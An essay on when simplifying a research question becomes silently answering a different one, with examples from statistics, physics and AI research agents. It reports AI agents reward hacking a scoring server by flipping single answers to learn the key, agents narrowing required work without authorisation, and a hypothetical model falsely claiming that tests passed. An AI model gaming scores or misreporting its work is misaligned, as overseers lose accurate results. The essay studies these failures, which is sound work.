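# Legitimate Research Simplification and Silent Substitution of the Question

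## Simplifying a research question and replacing it

Researchers seldom study exactly the question they care about. A cancer biologist works with mice, and an aircraft designer tests a scale model in a wind tunnel. Both are legitimate simplifications. Simplifying becomes a fault when researchers replace the original question with an easier one and don't say so in their report. Statisticians and medical researchers have worried about this for decades. It is now a practical problem in AI too, because laboratories have begun to hand whole research projects to AI systems that plan the experiments, run them and write up the results.

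The target question is the question that the research was meant to answer, as it was commissioned or announced. The commissioner is whoever set that question and will rely on the answer, such as a funder or a manager. A simplified study is a study of an easier, smaller or more idealised version of the target question. The bearing of its result is whatever that result entails about the target question, or makes more or less likely, and this can be very little even when the study is careful.

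### One study, four reports

The following example is invented, including the numbers. A company has a training method that should make AI models more honest about their work. Its head of safety asks a research team whether the method stops the company's large model from making false claims about its work in tasks that last days. In a typical case, the model would write that all the tests passed when it had never run them.

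Tasks of that length are slow and expensive, so the team uses a small model and 200 coding tasks of about ten minutes each, all from one dataset. It runs the model on every task before and after the training, and counts the final messages that contradict the record of what the model did. The count falls from 60 (30%) before the training to 14 (7%) after it. Even this count is a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one the question is about, because it misses any false claim that the record doesn't contradict. Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint. For example, they may measure blood pressure in place of strokes.

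Now the team has to write it up.

It could call the work a pilot study, meaning a small preliminary study that tests whether and how the main study can go ahead. The title is "Pilot for a study of false claims in multi-day tasks". The team writes that the counting procedure works, that the large model and the long tasks come next provided the rate in the small model has at least halved, and that the company's question is still open. Health researchers use the idea in much the same way. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Technology-Based Interventions in Disability and Rehabilitation* (2026) describes feasibility studies as preliminary research on whether a main study can and should follow, with more attention to process than to outcomes. (It also notes that researchers have long used "pilot" and "feasibility" interchangeably, which has not helped.)

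Suppose instead that there is no money for a next stage. The team titles its report "The method reduces false claims by a small model in ten-minute tasks". In the opening paragraph, it explains that the company asked about the large model and tasks lasting days, that the team cut both in the second week for lack of computing time, and that it does not know whether the result carries over. In a disclosed narrowing like this one, the team answers a smaller question than the one it was set and tells the reader and the commissioner what changed, when and why.

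A worse version keeps that paragraph word for word but changes the title to "Training method stops AI models from making false claims about their work" and repeats the title in the summary. The team has disclosed that it narrowed the question, but it still claims to have answered the full one. A busy executive may well not read far enough to learn about the small model and the short tasks.

Or the team could delete the paragraph too. The report now begins, "We tested whether the method stops AI models from making false claims about their work in extended tasks", and the answer is yes. This is silent substitution, which means answering a different question and presenting the result as an answer to the target question. The methods section still correctly gives the model's name and the dataset, and an expert could work out from them how small the study was. But the team hasn't told the head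 of safety that it answered a different question from the one she asked, and ten minutes is short for an "extended" task.

All four reports rest on the same 400 runs and the same code, so a statistician who rechecked the data would find them equally sound. They differ only in how well the company's question, the team's work, and the team's claim match one another. Nobody can therefore detect a silent substitution from the data alone. A reader needs to compare the report with the original question, preferably in writing.

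The team could also have simplified the study by building a toy model, a deliberately simple and idealised model that isolates one mechanism, rather than a smaller copy of the real thing. A few equations could describe a worker who earns a bonus for every task he calls finished and an inspector who checks one task in ten. The equations would not include an AI system, but they might explain why false claims are rewarded. The team could write up this model in any of the four ways above.

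### Fabrication, error and giving up

Silent substitution is easy to confuse with fabrication, but the two call for different checks. The US Office of Research Integrity (2025), which oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service supports, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Its definition of falsification covers manipulating materials or equipment, and changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Every number in the silent report is true. The team would have committed fabrication if it had run 50 tasks and invented results for the other 150, or falsification if it had quietly deleted the awkward tasks.

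One way to tell these faults apart is to imagine that somebody corrects all the numbers. If the team had really studied the large model over several days but invented its results, true results would repair the report. The same goes for an ordinary error, such as a bug in the counting script that turned 40 false claims into 14. With silent substitution there is nothing to correct in the numbers, and the head of safety still lacks an answer to her question. (A mistake can also cause a substitution. If the team loaded the small model by accident and believed throughout that it was testing the large one, its figures would be accurate and its report would still answer the wrong question.)

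*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes misattribution, a fault that lies between inventing numbers and substituting questions. The reported number is real but comes from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the text describes. The researchers labelled by hand 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI systems. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the system's own files but belonged to something other than what the text described. An automatic search for the reported value, the obvious test for invention, accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. The researchers also did not treat a missing number as proof of invention, since a system may compute a value and never save it. Misattribution resembles silent substitution on the scale of a single figure, but it makes the sentence reporting the figure false, whereas under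 silent substitution that sentence may be true.

A team may also give up on the question. It writes to the head of safety that it did not study multi-day tasks because they were too expensive, and that it has no answer. She will be disappointed, but she knows her question is still unanswered and can ask somebody else.

The definition of silent substitution does not mention intent, because the commissioner's risk is the same whether the team hid the change, forgot to mention it or never noticed it. In each case, she is about to act on the answer to a question she did not ask. Leaving intent out also means that one can apply the term to an AI system without first settling whether such a system intends anything. Misconduct rules do consider intent, with good reason, since a finding can lead to punishment. Under the US rule, a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally,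 knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends that committees examine, among other things, whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors moved the data towards the hypothesis.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the fault an early name in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957). Statistics students learn about two kinds of error: rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. Kimball added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He called this definition "almost ludicrous", then gave four cases from consulting practice.

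In one of them, an engineer brings a statistician 19 numbers, from 25.6 down to 0.7. He describes them as a sample of particle sizes, says that his method cannot detect anything smaller than 0.7, and asks how to estimate the mean and variance. The busy statistician gives him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which is the correct reference for a sample with its lower end missing, and both men are satisfied. The engineer comes back only when one of his statistics falls far outside the reprint's table, and the two discover that the numbers were never a sample of particle sizes. He had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage exceeded each size. The sizes were fixed and the percentages were random, so the problem called for a different method.

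Kimball thought statisticians mostly made such errors "in good faith", and he blamed them on poor communication between the person with the problem and the person with the technique. He also saw that nobody could count these errors, because they come to light only when somebody corrects them.

The error Kimball described differs slightly from silent substitution. His consultants usually answered the question correctly as the client put it, but the client had put it badly. In the invented example, the head of safety states her question clearly and the team answers a different one. David Hand described something closer to this in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), where he accused many statisticians of pursuing "mathematically tractable alternatives" to what researchers need to know. He added that this was "not merely an issue of using simplifying models", because standard methods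 could have answered some of the neglected questions correctly.

One of Hand's examples shows how much the choice of question can affect a result. In a trial of two antibiotics for stomach ulcers, 11 patients in each group dropped out because of side effects. Among those who stayed, 11 of 18 (61%) recovered on one drug and 13 of 15 (87%) on the other. If the dropouts count as failures, the recovery rates become 11 of 29 (38%) and 13 of 26 (50%), and the gap between the drugs shrinks by more than half. The first pair of figures is useful to a pharmacologist studying what the drugs do in patients who can tolerate them, while a doctor deciding what to prescribe needs the second. Hand regards both questions as legitimate, but a doctor given the pharmacologist's figures without explanation has the wrong answer for her purpose.

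Sometimes the substitute question is so close to the original that the difference is hard to notice. Schwartz and Carpenter describe public-health studies that examine why individuals in one population differ when the question is why populations or periods differ. For example, the factors that make one person homeless rather than another may not explain why homelessness rose.

Research need not be exact. The statistics magazine Significance attributes to the statistician George Box a distinction between a "big approximation", which replaces the problem one wants to solve with one that can be solved, and a "small approximation", made in solving that second problem. Every study involves the big one. The statistician John Tukey considered an approximate answer to the right question far better than an exact answer to the wrong one.

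### When somebody else changes the question

Another of Kimball's errors began with a telephone call about comparing two correlations, and was discovered only because the two men later met at a seminar and happened to talk. Such a chance discovery is less likely when the work is delegated to an AI system.

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research over many steps with little or no human help. People mainly provide a task specification, which states the question, the required work and the conditions for success. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, set 15 open research problems for agents. Their specifications give a fair idea of the form. Each contains the direction to pursue, the parts of the set-up that the agent must hold fixed, the "design space" it may explore, the scientist's success conditions,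 the files to deliver, rules of conduct and the available computing resources. One scientist asked how much realistic hardware noise a certain quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

The split between fixed parts and design space helps show what counts as changing the question. If the specification leaves the choice of simulation technique open, an agent can pick one that needs little compute without changing the question. But an agent that tried only very mild noise and then declared the method robust would have answered a different question. Where the specification spells everything out, as Lee and colleagues intended theirs to do, an agent cannot use Kimball's excuse that the question was badly put.

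The agent also leaves a log, or trajectory, which records what it did step by step. If the agent dropped part of the question, the log is the place to look for when that happened. But as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, people who read an agent's report often never see its code or logs. Reading logs also takes a long time. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, then spent over a hundred hours on the logs.

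A scientist who narrows her own question knows what she gave up and interprets her result accordingly. When she delegates the research, someone else changes the question, and she knows only what is in the report. Human assistants and contractors create the same gap, but she can usually call them and ask.

Lee and colleagues call one such change "self-directed scope reduction", in which an agent, without authorization, replaces required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. They concede that such changes can be reasonable in research. Their category only partly overlaps with silent substitution, because permission and disclosure are separate matters. An agent that drops half the experiments on its own initiative and reports this on the first page has exceeded its instructions but has disclosed the narrowing.

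### Three candidate criteria

There are three obvious candidates for the line between a legitimate simplification and a silent substitution:

- Disclosure: the researcher tells the reader and the commissioner what changed, when and why.
- Preservation of the original question: the target question keeps its place as the one that still needs an answer, and the simpler question does not take over its name.
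- A plain statement of bearing: the researcher states how far the simplified result bears on the target question.

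## How a simpler study can bear on a harder question

A researcher needs to know why a simplified result bears on the target question in order to state how far it does. Mathematics has the clearest cases. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya advised readers who were stuck to look for an auxiliary problem, one they would study only because it might help with the original. One of his examples is the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. Substituting y for x² gives y² − 13y + 36 = 0, a quadratic that is easier to solve and has the solutions y = 4 and y = 9.

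But the exercise was to find x, so the pupil still has to take square roots, which gives 2, −2, 3 and −3. If she hands in "4 and 9", her answer is wrong even though her algebra is correct.

Pólya included this return to the original problem in his method. He told readers who had found a related problem to ask whether they could use its result, or at least its method. Sometimes solving the easier problem gives only some information about the harder one, and Pólya called such an easier problem "less ambitious". Most research outside mathematics is less ambitious in this sense, so the researcher has to work out how much she has learned about the harder question.

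### Idealisations and toy models

Scientists usually simplify by idealising, which means assuming something they know to be false. They treat a planet as a point, or a gas as particles that never attract one another. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described the standard form in "Galilean Idealization" (1985). A scientist distorts a problem to make it tractable and later puts the complications back, a few at a time. (The name refers to Galileo, who worked out how bodies would fall if there were no air.)

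Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss one of McMullin's examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr assumed that the nucleus stays still and that the electron moves slowly enough for relativity not to matter. Both assumptions are false, but the model still gave a value for the Rydberg constant close to the one physicists had already measured from the light that hydrogen emits. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity. His version predicted a fine structure in hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's model had missed, and it gave the same results as Bohr's for slow electrons. Physicists could now see that the false assumption about speed had not mattered very much.

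Michael Weisberg argued in "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007) that scientists do not always plan to put back the complications they remove. In what he called minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that make the difference to a phenomenon and permanently leave out the rest, because more detail would obscure the explanation. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several models with conflicting assumptions and use each for what it does well, as weather forecasters do. The invented pilot study of false claims is Galilean, because the team promises to add the large model and the long tasks later. The equations about a worker and an inspector are minimalist, so no fuller version is meant to follow.

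Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that toy models are meant to give individual scientists understanding. They distinguish embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from autonomous ones, which stand alone. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, gives an example of each. Her embedded example is the Ising model of magnetism, which belongs to statistical mechanics, and her autonomous example is the two Lotka–Volterra equations for how the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall together. On the account Reutlinger and colleagues defend, an embedded model can help a scientist understand how something actually comes about, while an autonomous one often shows only how it possibly could.

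*Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) illustrates the weaker kind of understanding with Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. People on a grid move house when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and the grid ends up sharply divided even if everybody would have been content in a mixed area. The model shows how Chicago could have become as segregated as it was in 1968. It can't show that these preferences were the actual cause, because discrimination by landlords and banks, which Schelling left out, might produce the same pattern. Such a study can fairly conclude that mild preferences can produce segregation, but whether they segregated Chicago is a different question.

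### Whether the simplification has to come out again

Sommerfeld's correction is reassuring because he removed a false assumption and looked at what changed. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), denied that scientists generally need to do this. She described idealisations as rampant and unchecked, and thought some were permanent. Scientists often don't try to remove them, either because the idealised version shows the main causes more clearly or because the accurate one is beyond human minds and computers. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan (2019) added that scientists seldom start from a complete picture of the world and strip it down. They often start with something simple and build it up, so there is no series of simplifications to reverse.

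Luo and Chua accept a good deal of this. Nobody has a complete description of anything, and if justification required one, Bohr's model would have been unjustified in the 1920s, when physicists knew nothing about the inside of the proton. But they think the critics have attacked a standard that exists mainly in philosophy. On their view, a scientist only needs to show that her model is close enough, in the respects that matter for her purpose, to something more realistic, which may well be idealised itself. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but it is useless for studying facial expressions.

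The easiest way to check a simplification is to loosen one of its assumptions. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of n moles of gas (R is a constant). It assumes that the particles take up no room and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, accounts for the attraction with a constant a and for the room the particles take up with a constant b. As a and b shrink to zero, it becomes the ideal gas law. A chemist can therefore work out when the ideal law is safe to use, which is at low pressure and high temperature.

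Sometimes researchers can't relax a simplifying assumption within the original model and need a different method to find out whether a result depends on it. The early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, because physicists could not otherwise solve Einstein's equations exactly. For a long time, many suspected that the singularities in these models, where the theory breaks down, were products of the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used a different kind of mathematics to prove that singularities arise under much more general conditions, without assuming symmetry.

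A researcher can also test a simplification by measuring. *Using math in physics* (Redish, 2020), a guide for physics teachers, compares balls 10 cm across dropped from 3 metres. The iron ball takes about 0.8 seconds to land and the Styrofoam one about 1.4. Wooden and aluminium balls land at almost the same moment as the iron one, though most people would guess that the wooden ball lands somewhere between iron and Styrofoam. Air resistance becomes noticeable only for balls with less than a few per cent of the iron ball's mass. The model that ignores air therefore works much better than intuition suggests, and it takes an experiment to show this.

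Luo and Chua's demand seems about right for commissioned research, because a commissioner who will act on the answer needs to know where the model stops working. Somebody who studies magnetism for its own sake can perhaps accept an unchecked idealisation. The phrase "close enough" is the weak point, because Luo and Chua tie it to the model's purpose, and a researcher who can choose the purpose after seeing the results will find nearly any model close enough for some purpose. In a commissioned study, the target question settles the purpose in advance, provided somebody wrote it down.

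### Four relations between the simple question and the target

In the best case, solving the simple question solves the target question. Pólya's equation is an example, since each value of y gives the values of x by a step that cannot fail. A researcher who can prove such a connection loses nothing by working on the simple question, as long as she remembers to take the last step.

In other cases only a failure is conclusive. Suppose the company in the invented example advertises that its honesty training works on models of every size. If the training fails on the small model, the claim is false and there is no need to test the large one. Success on the small model would prove much less. If the company had claimed only that the training works on large models, a failure on the small one might be discouraging, but it would not refute the claim.

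A simpler question can also approximate the target question within a known error. The equation for a swinging pendulum is hard to solve because it contains the sine of the angle, so students replace the sine with the angle itself. This overstates the force pulling the pendulum back by about 0.5% at 10 degrees, about 5% at 30 degrees, and 21% at 60 degrees. The student can decide beforehand how much error to accept. Redish gives a similar rule for the electric field near a charged plate, which textbooks treat as infinitely large. Charge farther away than about 20 times one's distance from the plate contributes only a few per cent of the field, so the textbook answer is good one millimetre above the plate if the edges are at least two centimetres away.

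Researchers can easily believe they have this relation when they don't. Antoniou and Thébault (2024), in *Theories Without Models*, call an idealisation controlled if current science can explain why its effect is negligible to the required degree. Accurate predictions alone don't meet this standard. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, matches experiments very closely, but its predictions come from the first few terms of an infinite series. Antoniou and Thébault argue that nobody can show from within the theory why it is safe to drop the rest.

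Usually, a result on the simpler question only makes some answer to the target question more or less likely. Mouse experiments provide this kind of evidence about human medicine, and surrogate endpoints provide it about patients' survival. A proxy of this kind has misled chip designers. Most experiments on AI systems also provide only this kind of evidence. No proof connects performance on 200 ten-minute coding tasks to performance on a week-long project, and nobody can bound the error in predicting one from the other.

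### The cost of misstating the bearing

Suppose the head of safety in the invented example starts with a probability of 0.30 that the training works on the large model in multi-day tasks. Suppose also that the small study has a 0.8 probability of coming out positive if the training does work there, and a 0.5 probability if it doesn't, since many methods work on easy tasks but fail on hard ones.

Now imagine 1,000 training methods like this one. Of the 300 that work in long tasks, 240 pass the small study. Of the 700 that don't, 350 pass it as well. That makes 590 methods with a positive result, and 240 of them, or 41%, do what she wants. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

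(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41

The silent report gives her the same positive result as though the team had tested her actual question. In a direct test, a method that doesn't work would seldom pass, say with probability 0.05. Then only 35 of the 700 bad methods get through, and the calculation becomes:

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87

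So she believes the chance of failure is about one in eight when it is closer to six in ten, entirely because the report gave her the wrong idea of what the team had tested.

More data of the same kind would not close the gap. With 2,000 short tasks instead of 200, the team would know the small model's rate of false claims very precisely. But the 0.5 comes mostly from methods that work on short tasks and fail on long ones, and a larger sample of short tasks cannot distinguish these from methods that work on both. The small study is still useful, because a negative result would have lowered her probability from 0.30 to about 0.15, which might be reason enough to drop the method and save the money.

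Nobody knows these likelihoods in real research, so giving the 0.5 to two decimal places would be false precision. A team can still look up how often earlier results on small models carried over to large ones. Failing that, it can estimate how often it would see this result if the answer to the target question were no. Even a rough estimate, such as "quite often", is useful to the head of safety.

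### Ising's chain of magnets

In 1922 the physicist Wilhelm Lenz set his student Ernst Ising a problem about ferromagnetism, the ability of iron to stay magnetic without an outside field. According to *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017), the goal was to explain ferromagnetism in a three-dimensional solid. (The Ising cited here is Ernst's son, Thomas.) Lenz had suggested that each atom acts as a small magnet that can point in only two directions. Ising added the assumptions that only neighbours affect each other and that a neighbouring pair has less energy when both magnets point the same way.

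He could not do the calculation in three dimensions, and nobody has managed an exact one since. He solved the model for a single line of magnets. In the modern notation that de Oliveira (2025), in *Origins of the Ising model*, uses, slightly condensed, the magnetisation of a long chain as a fraction of its maximum is

m = sinh h / √(sinh² h + e^(−4K))

where h is the strength of the outside field and K the strength of the pull between neighbours, each relative to the energy of heat. When the field vanishes, h is zero, so sinh h is zero and m is zero too, at any temperature above absolute zero. The chain does not stay magnetic. The reason is that one can turn over every magnet beyond some point in the chain and upset only the one pair at the break. A break costs the same small amount of energy however many magnets turn, so heat scatters breaks all along the chain and the two directions cancel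 out.

This result is correct. It also refuted a prediction of Pierre Weiss's older theory, in which each magnet responds to the average of all the others, because that theory predicts magnetism in any number of dimensions, including one. But Lenz had asked about solids. In his 1924 thesis, Ising conceded that a spatial model could conceivably have the stability that the chain lacks and that the calculation did not seem feasible. He still concluded that "it is to be expected" that the negative result holds there as well. *A new look at Ernst Ising's thesis* (2025) describes the published paper as a greatly reduced version of the thesis, and *Schottky's forgotten step to the Ising model* (2022) says that Ising "tightened his conclusion" in it. He wrote in the abstract that his finding "also extends to the three-dimensional model".

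Ising (1925), in *Contribution to the Theory of Ferromagnetism*, extended his result for a single chain of magnets to three dimensions by imagining many chains side by side, with such a strong pull between them that each layer of magnets could only turn over as a whole. The crystal then behaves like a single chain whose links are layers, and the formula again gives no magnetism without a field. He expected this special case to favour magnetism more than a general three-dimensional model would, so he took the matter as settled. But he kept the layers at a fixed size while the chain grew without limit. Turning one layer against the next takes energy in proportion to the number of magnets in the layer. In a crystal that is large in every direction, this takes so much energy that it practically never happens.

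De Oliveira notes that Herzfeld remarked in 1925 that the three-dimensional result still needed a proof, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli thought it quite likely that the three-dimensional model would be magnetic after all. Rudolf Peierls supplied an argument for magnetism in *On Ising's model of ferromagnetism* (1936). In a flat sheet, the energy needed to reverse a patch of magnets grows with the length L of the patch's outline. Longer outlines can take more shapes, up to roughly 3^L, but heat produces each one with a probability of only about e^(−2KL). At low temperatures K is large, so this probability falls with L faster than the number of shapes grows. Large reversed patches are therefore rare, and most of the magnets keep pointing the same way.

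Peierls added that the same held "a fortiori" in three dimensions. His proof was not quite strict, as *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) points out, but work in 1964 confirmed the conclusion.

Peierls and Ising both drew conclusions about three-dimensional solids from models with fewer dimensions, but only Peierls's inference was valid. A solid is a stack of two-dimensional sheets, and the extra neighbours above and below each magnet help keep it in line. Order in the sheet therefore guarantees order in the solid, so Peierls answered the harder question by answering the simpler one. Ising found disorder in a one-dimensional chain, but a solid could still be ordered because its magnets have neighbours that the chain lacks. His result could at most make disorder in the solid more probable, yet he reported it as conclusive. Although his toy model was embedded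 in a well-confirmed theory, that did not justify the inference.

Ising's abstract opens by explaining that the paper is essentially about a "linear body", and any physicist who read it could tell what he had solved from what he had only argued. That openness is probably why Herzfeld could object within the year.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI explained more carefully how their simpler study bore on the harder question. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which nobody could test directly because such systems did not yet exist. They used a small language model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the large model on the small one's answers, including its mistakes, and found that the large model usually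 did better than the small one.

They also listed ways in which their experiment differs from the real problem. A future system trained on vast amounts of human writing may imitate human errors very easily, perhaps more easily than their large model imitated the small one's. Their test tasks were also ones that people can already do and write about, so the large model may have met similar material in its training text, whereas no such text exists for a task beyond any human. Both differences could make the experiment easier than the real problem, so a reader can be less confident that its results carry over.

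In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a version of this stand-in problem to nine AI research agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered". If the weak teacher gets 60% right and the strong student would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the student to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

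The number is striking, but it comes from a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, on one kind of data. To check whether the gains held elsewhere, Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding problems, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The better idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the untrained student's guesses, which the method relied on, were much worse. That failure shows that the second method doesn't work in every domain, while the first method's success on two more datasets is encouraging evidence.

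The researchers then tried one of the top ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The idea had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small setting, but its best version gained only half a point on the production model, which is within the noise. The small-setting result was therefore not enough to predict the outcome in production. The researchers tried only one way of eliciting the model's judgements and suspect they did it badly, so this single attempt doesn't show that the idea cannot work at scale.

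The score in the original setting is probably also somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect practicing on the test set. Some agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that defeat its purpose. They flipped the answer to one test item at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was right. In the coding tasks, they ran the programs to check whether the code worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They used the chat data for the main search partly because it was harder to exploit in these ways, and they recommend using entirely new datasets to test any idea that agents find.

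The value of this evidence depends on the target question. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems where the outcome can be scored. Their experiment tests that fairly directly, although the comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The experiment is much further from the question Burns and colleagues started with, about people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A gain found on a small model disappeared on a production model, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to that harder question. In an August 2026 follow-up on agents that search for ways to fix misaligned behaviour in AI models, Anthropic called its evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and said it had not tested whether the gains survive extensive further training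 on other tasks.

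## Three criteria for the line and the objections to them

The three candidate criteria for telling a legitimate simplification from a silent substitution are disclosure, preservation of the original question, and a statement of bearing. Anthropic's remark that its evaluations are only proxies is a plain example of the third. The four reports on the invented honesty study provide a first test of all three.

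| Report | Disclosure | Preservation | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow title, with an explanation of the change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad title, with the same explanation | Yes, below the title | No | Title and text disagree |
| Broad title, no explanation | No | No | No |

The head of safety could rely on the first two reports, but the last two would mislead her. The preservation criterion classifies all four correctly, while the disclosure criterion allows the broad title as long as the explanation is somewhere in the text. But these examples were easy, and each criterion has problems with harder ones.

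### Disclosure

A researcher meets the disclosure criterion if the people who will rely on the result learn what changed, when and why, before they rely on it. A true explanation in the report is not enough if its main reader never reaches it, so the limits belong wherever the claim appears. Even a title can include limits such as "small model" and "ten-minute tasks", though it is too short to give the reasons for them.

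Some caveats are easy to find and still useless. The head of safety learns nothing about her experiment from "These results may not generalise to other settings", because that is true of every experiment. She needs a specific caveat, such as "You asked about tasks lasting days, and we tested tasks lasting ten minutes." One way to check a caveat is to imagine pasting it into another team's report, since if it would be just as true there, it probably discloses nothing. A human or an AI system can write any number of general caveats, so counting them is a poor way to measure candour.

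The timing of the change matters because it may reveal something about the result. Suppose the team first ran the large model on three long tasks, saw no improvement, and only then moved to the small model. It would be false for the team to report that it switched for lack of computing time, and if it reported the switch without the reason, it would leave out its best evidence. A switch made before the team had any results would not carry this information. Reporting guidelines for medical trials call for researchers to give reasons for changes as well as report them, probably because of cases like this.

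Readers can learn about the timing in two ways. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) distinguishes between historical transparency, which comes from a record made before the results, and contemporary transparency, where the researchers state in the report that they formed a hypothesis after seeing the results. The usual historical record is a preregistration, a dated document that sets out the hypotheses and planned analysis. Contemporary transparency takes less effort and works well for readers who trust the researchers.

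Disclosure isn't always necessary. A pupil who substitutes y for x² and then works back to x doesn't need to disclose the substitution. Disclosure isn't sufficient either, as the third report shows.

### Preservation of the original question

To meet this criterion, a report has to state the target question as the commissioner set it, say whether that question is still open, and avoid using its name for the simpler question. The silent report fails because it calls a ten-minute task "extended", which makes the two questions sound alike and gives readers no reason to ask about the difference.

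A researcher can mislead readers without changing the question. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a dialogue about research on language-processing software, describes two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both suspect that one technique beats its three rivals. On the first three datasets, both find that a rival does better. Ann accepts this result and publishes it, vaguely implying that she had expected it. Bob tries more datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. He never changes his question, but his readers get a less accurate picture of the techniques than Ann's do.

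One speaker in the dialogue defends Ann on these grounds, and the other condemns both of them. The dialogue recommends that preregistration let researchers reclassify a planned test as exploratory. Ann could then have said openly that the data had changed her mind.

Another difficulty is that some questions should be abandoned. Kimball's engineer wanted the mean and variance of a sample of particle sizes, but no such sample existed, so a statistician who kept to that question would have served him badly. A good question can also stop being worth answering, for instance if the company retires the large model during the study.

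The criterion can allow for this if it lets a question be withdrawn, as well as left open or answered, provided that the report gives the reason. The engineer should hear that his question has no answer and that another one does. Preservation rules out dropping a question from the record without saying what became of it.

### Which changes are worth mentioning

Every study narrows something. The team used 200 tasks rather than all possible tasks, and ran them in one particular month. A full list of such choices would make the two that matter hard to find. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) quotes the psychologist Norbert Kerr's remark that research reports "neither can nor should be detailed laboratory diaries". *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) adds that researchers needn't disclose the colour of their socks. Disclosure therefore needs a threshold of materiality that excludes details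 like sock colour but includes a change from days to minutes.

Rubin's 2017 article proposes a criterion for leaving a tested hypothesis out of a paper. A researcher may omit the hypothesis only if it is unrelated to the paper's conclusions and she tested it weakly.

The first condition exists because omissions can make a chance result look impressive. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one. If she reports only the positive result, her readers will think the risk was 5%. Rubin thinks this matters only when the hypotheses bear on the same conclusion. The second condition exists because a strong test may be useful to others, such as researchers pooling results from many studies.

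In commissioned research, a change is material if knowing about it could alter what the commissioner or another reader concludes or does. In the earlier calculation, the report didn't mention the change from long tasks to short ones, so the head of safety put the chance that the training works at 0.87, when the evidence supported 0.41. If she would release the model at anything above 0.8, knowing about the change would reverse her decision. Knowing that the team drew the 200 tasks from the second half of the dataset rather than the first would hardly affect her estimate, so the team can leave that out of the report.

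The team judges its own changes and has an incentive to find them small. It may also not know what the commissioner plans to do with the answer. Rubin admits that judgements of this kind are "relatively arbitrary and subjective", and advises researchers to err on the side of caution and consult their editors and reviewers. A team with a commissioner would do better to consult her.

### When nobody knows the bearing

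A report meets the bearing criterion if it states which answers to the target question the result rules out, which it makes more or less likely, and why. Mathematicians can often work this out for themselves, but a head of safety usually can't.

Bearing needs disclosure as well, because a careful statement of bearing can still leave out a good deal. The team that watched the large model fail on three long tasks could write an excellent page on how far small-model results carry over to large models. Every sentence might be true of the small study, and a reader still wouldn't learn about the three failures.

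The more common objection is that researchers often don't know how far a result carries over. They can say so, as the team does in its second report, and "we don't know" is a good enough statement of bearing. They can usually also name the difference most likely to stop the result from carrying over and say which way it would shift the result, as Burns and colleagues did for weak teachers and strong students, or describe the cheapest experiment that would reduce the uncertainty.

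Even a researcher who can do none of this knows what she measured and can say so. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) released five papers that AI agents wrote from start to finish, most of them on environmental mapping. One paper, on matching wetlands with similar flooding patterns, states that its endpoint is agreement with the labels in an official inventory, and that it did not measure flooding in the field or any benefit to wetland managers. The other four contain similar statements. Such a statement requires no extra data and stops readers from mistaking agreement with a map for knowledge of conditions on the ground.

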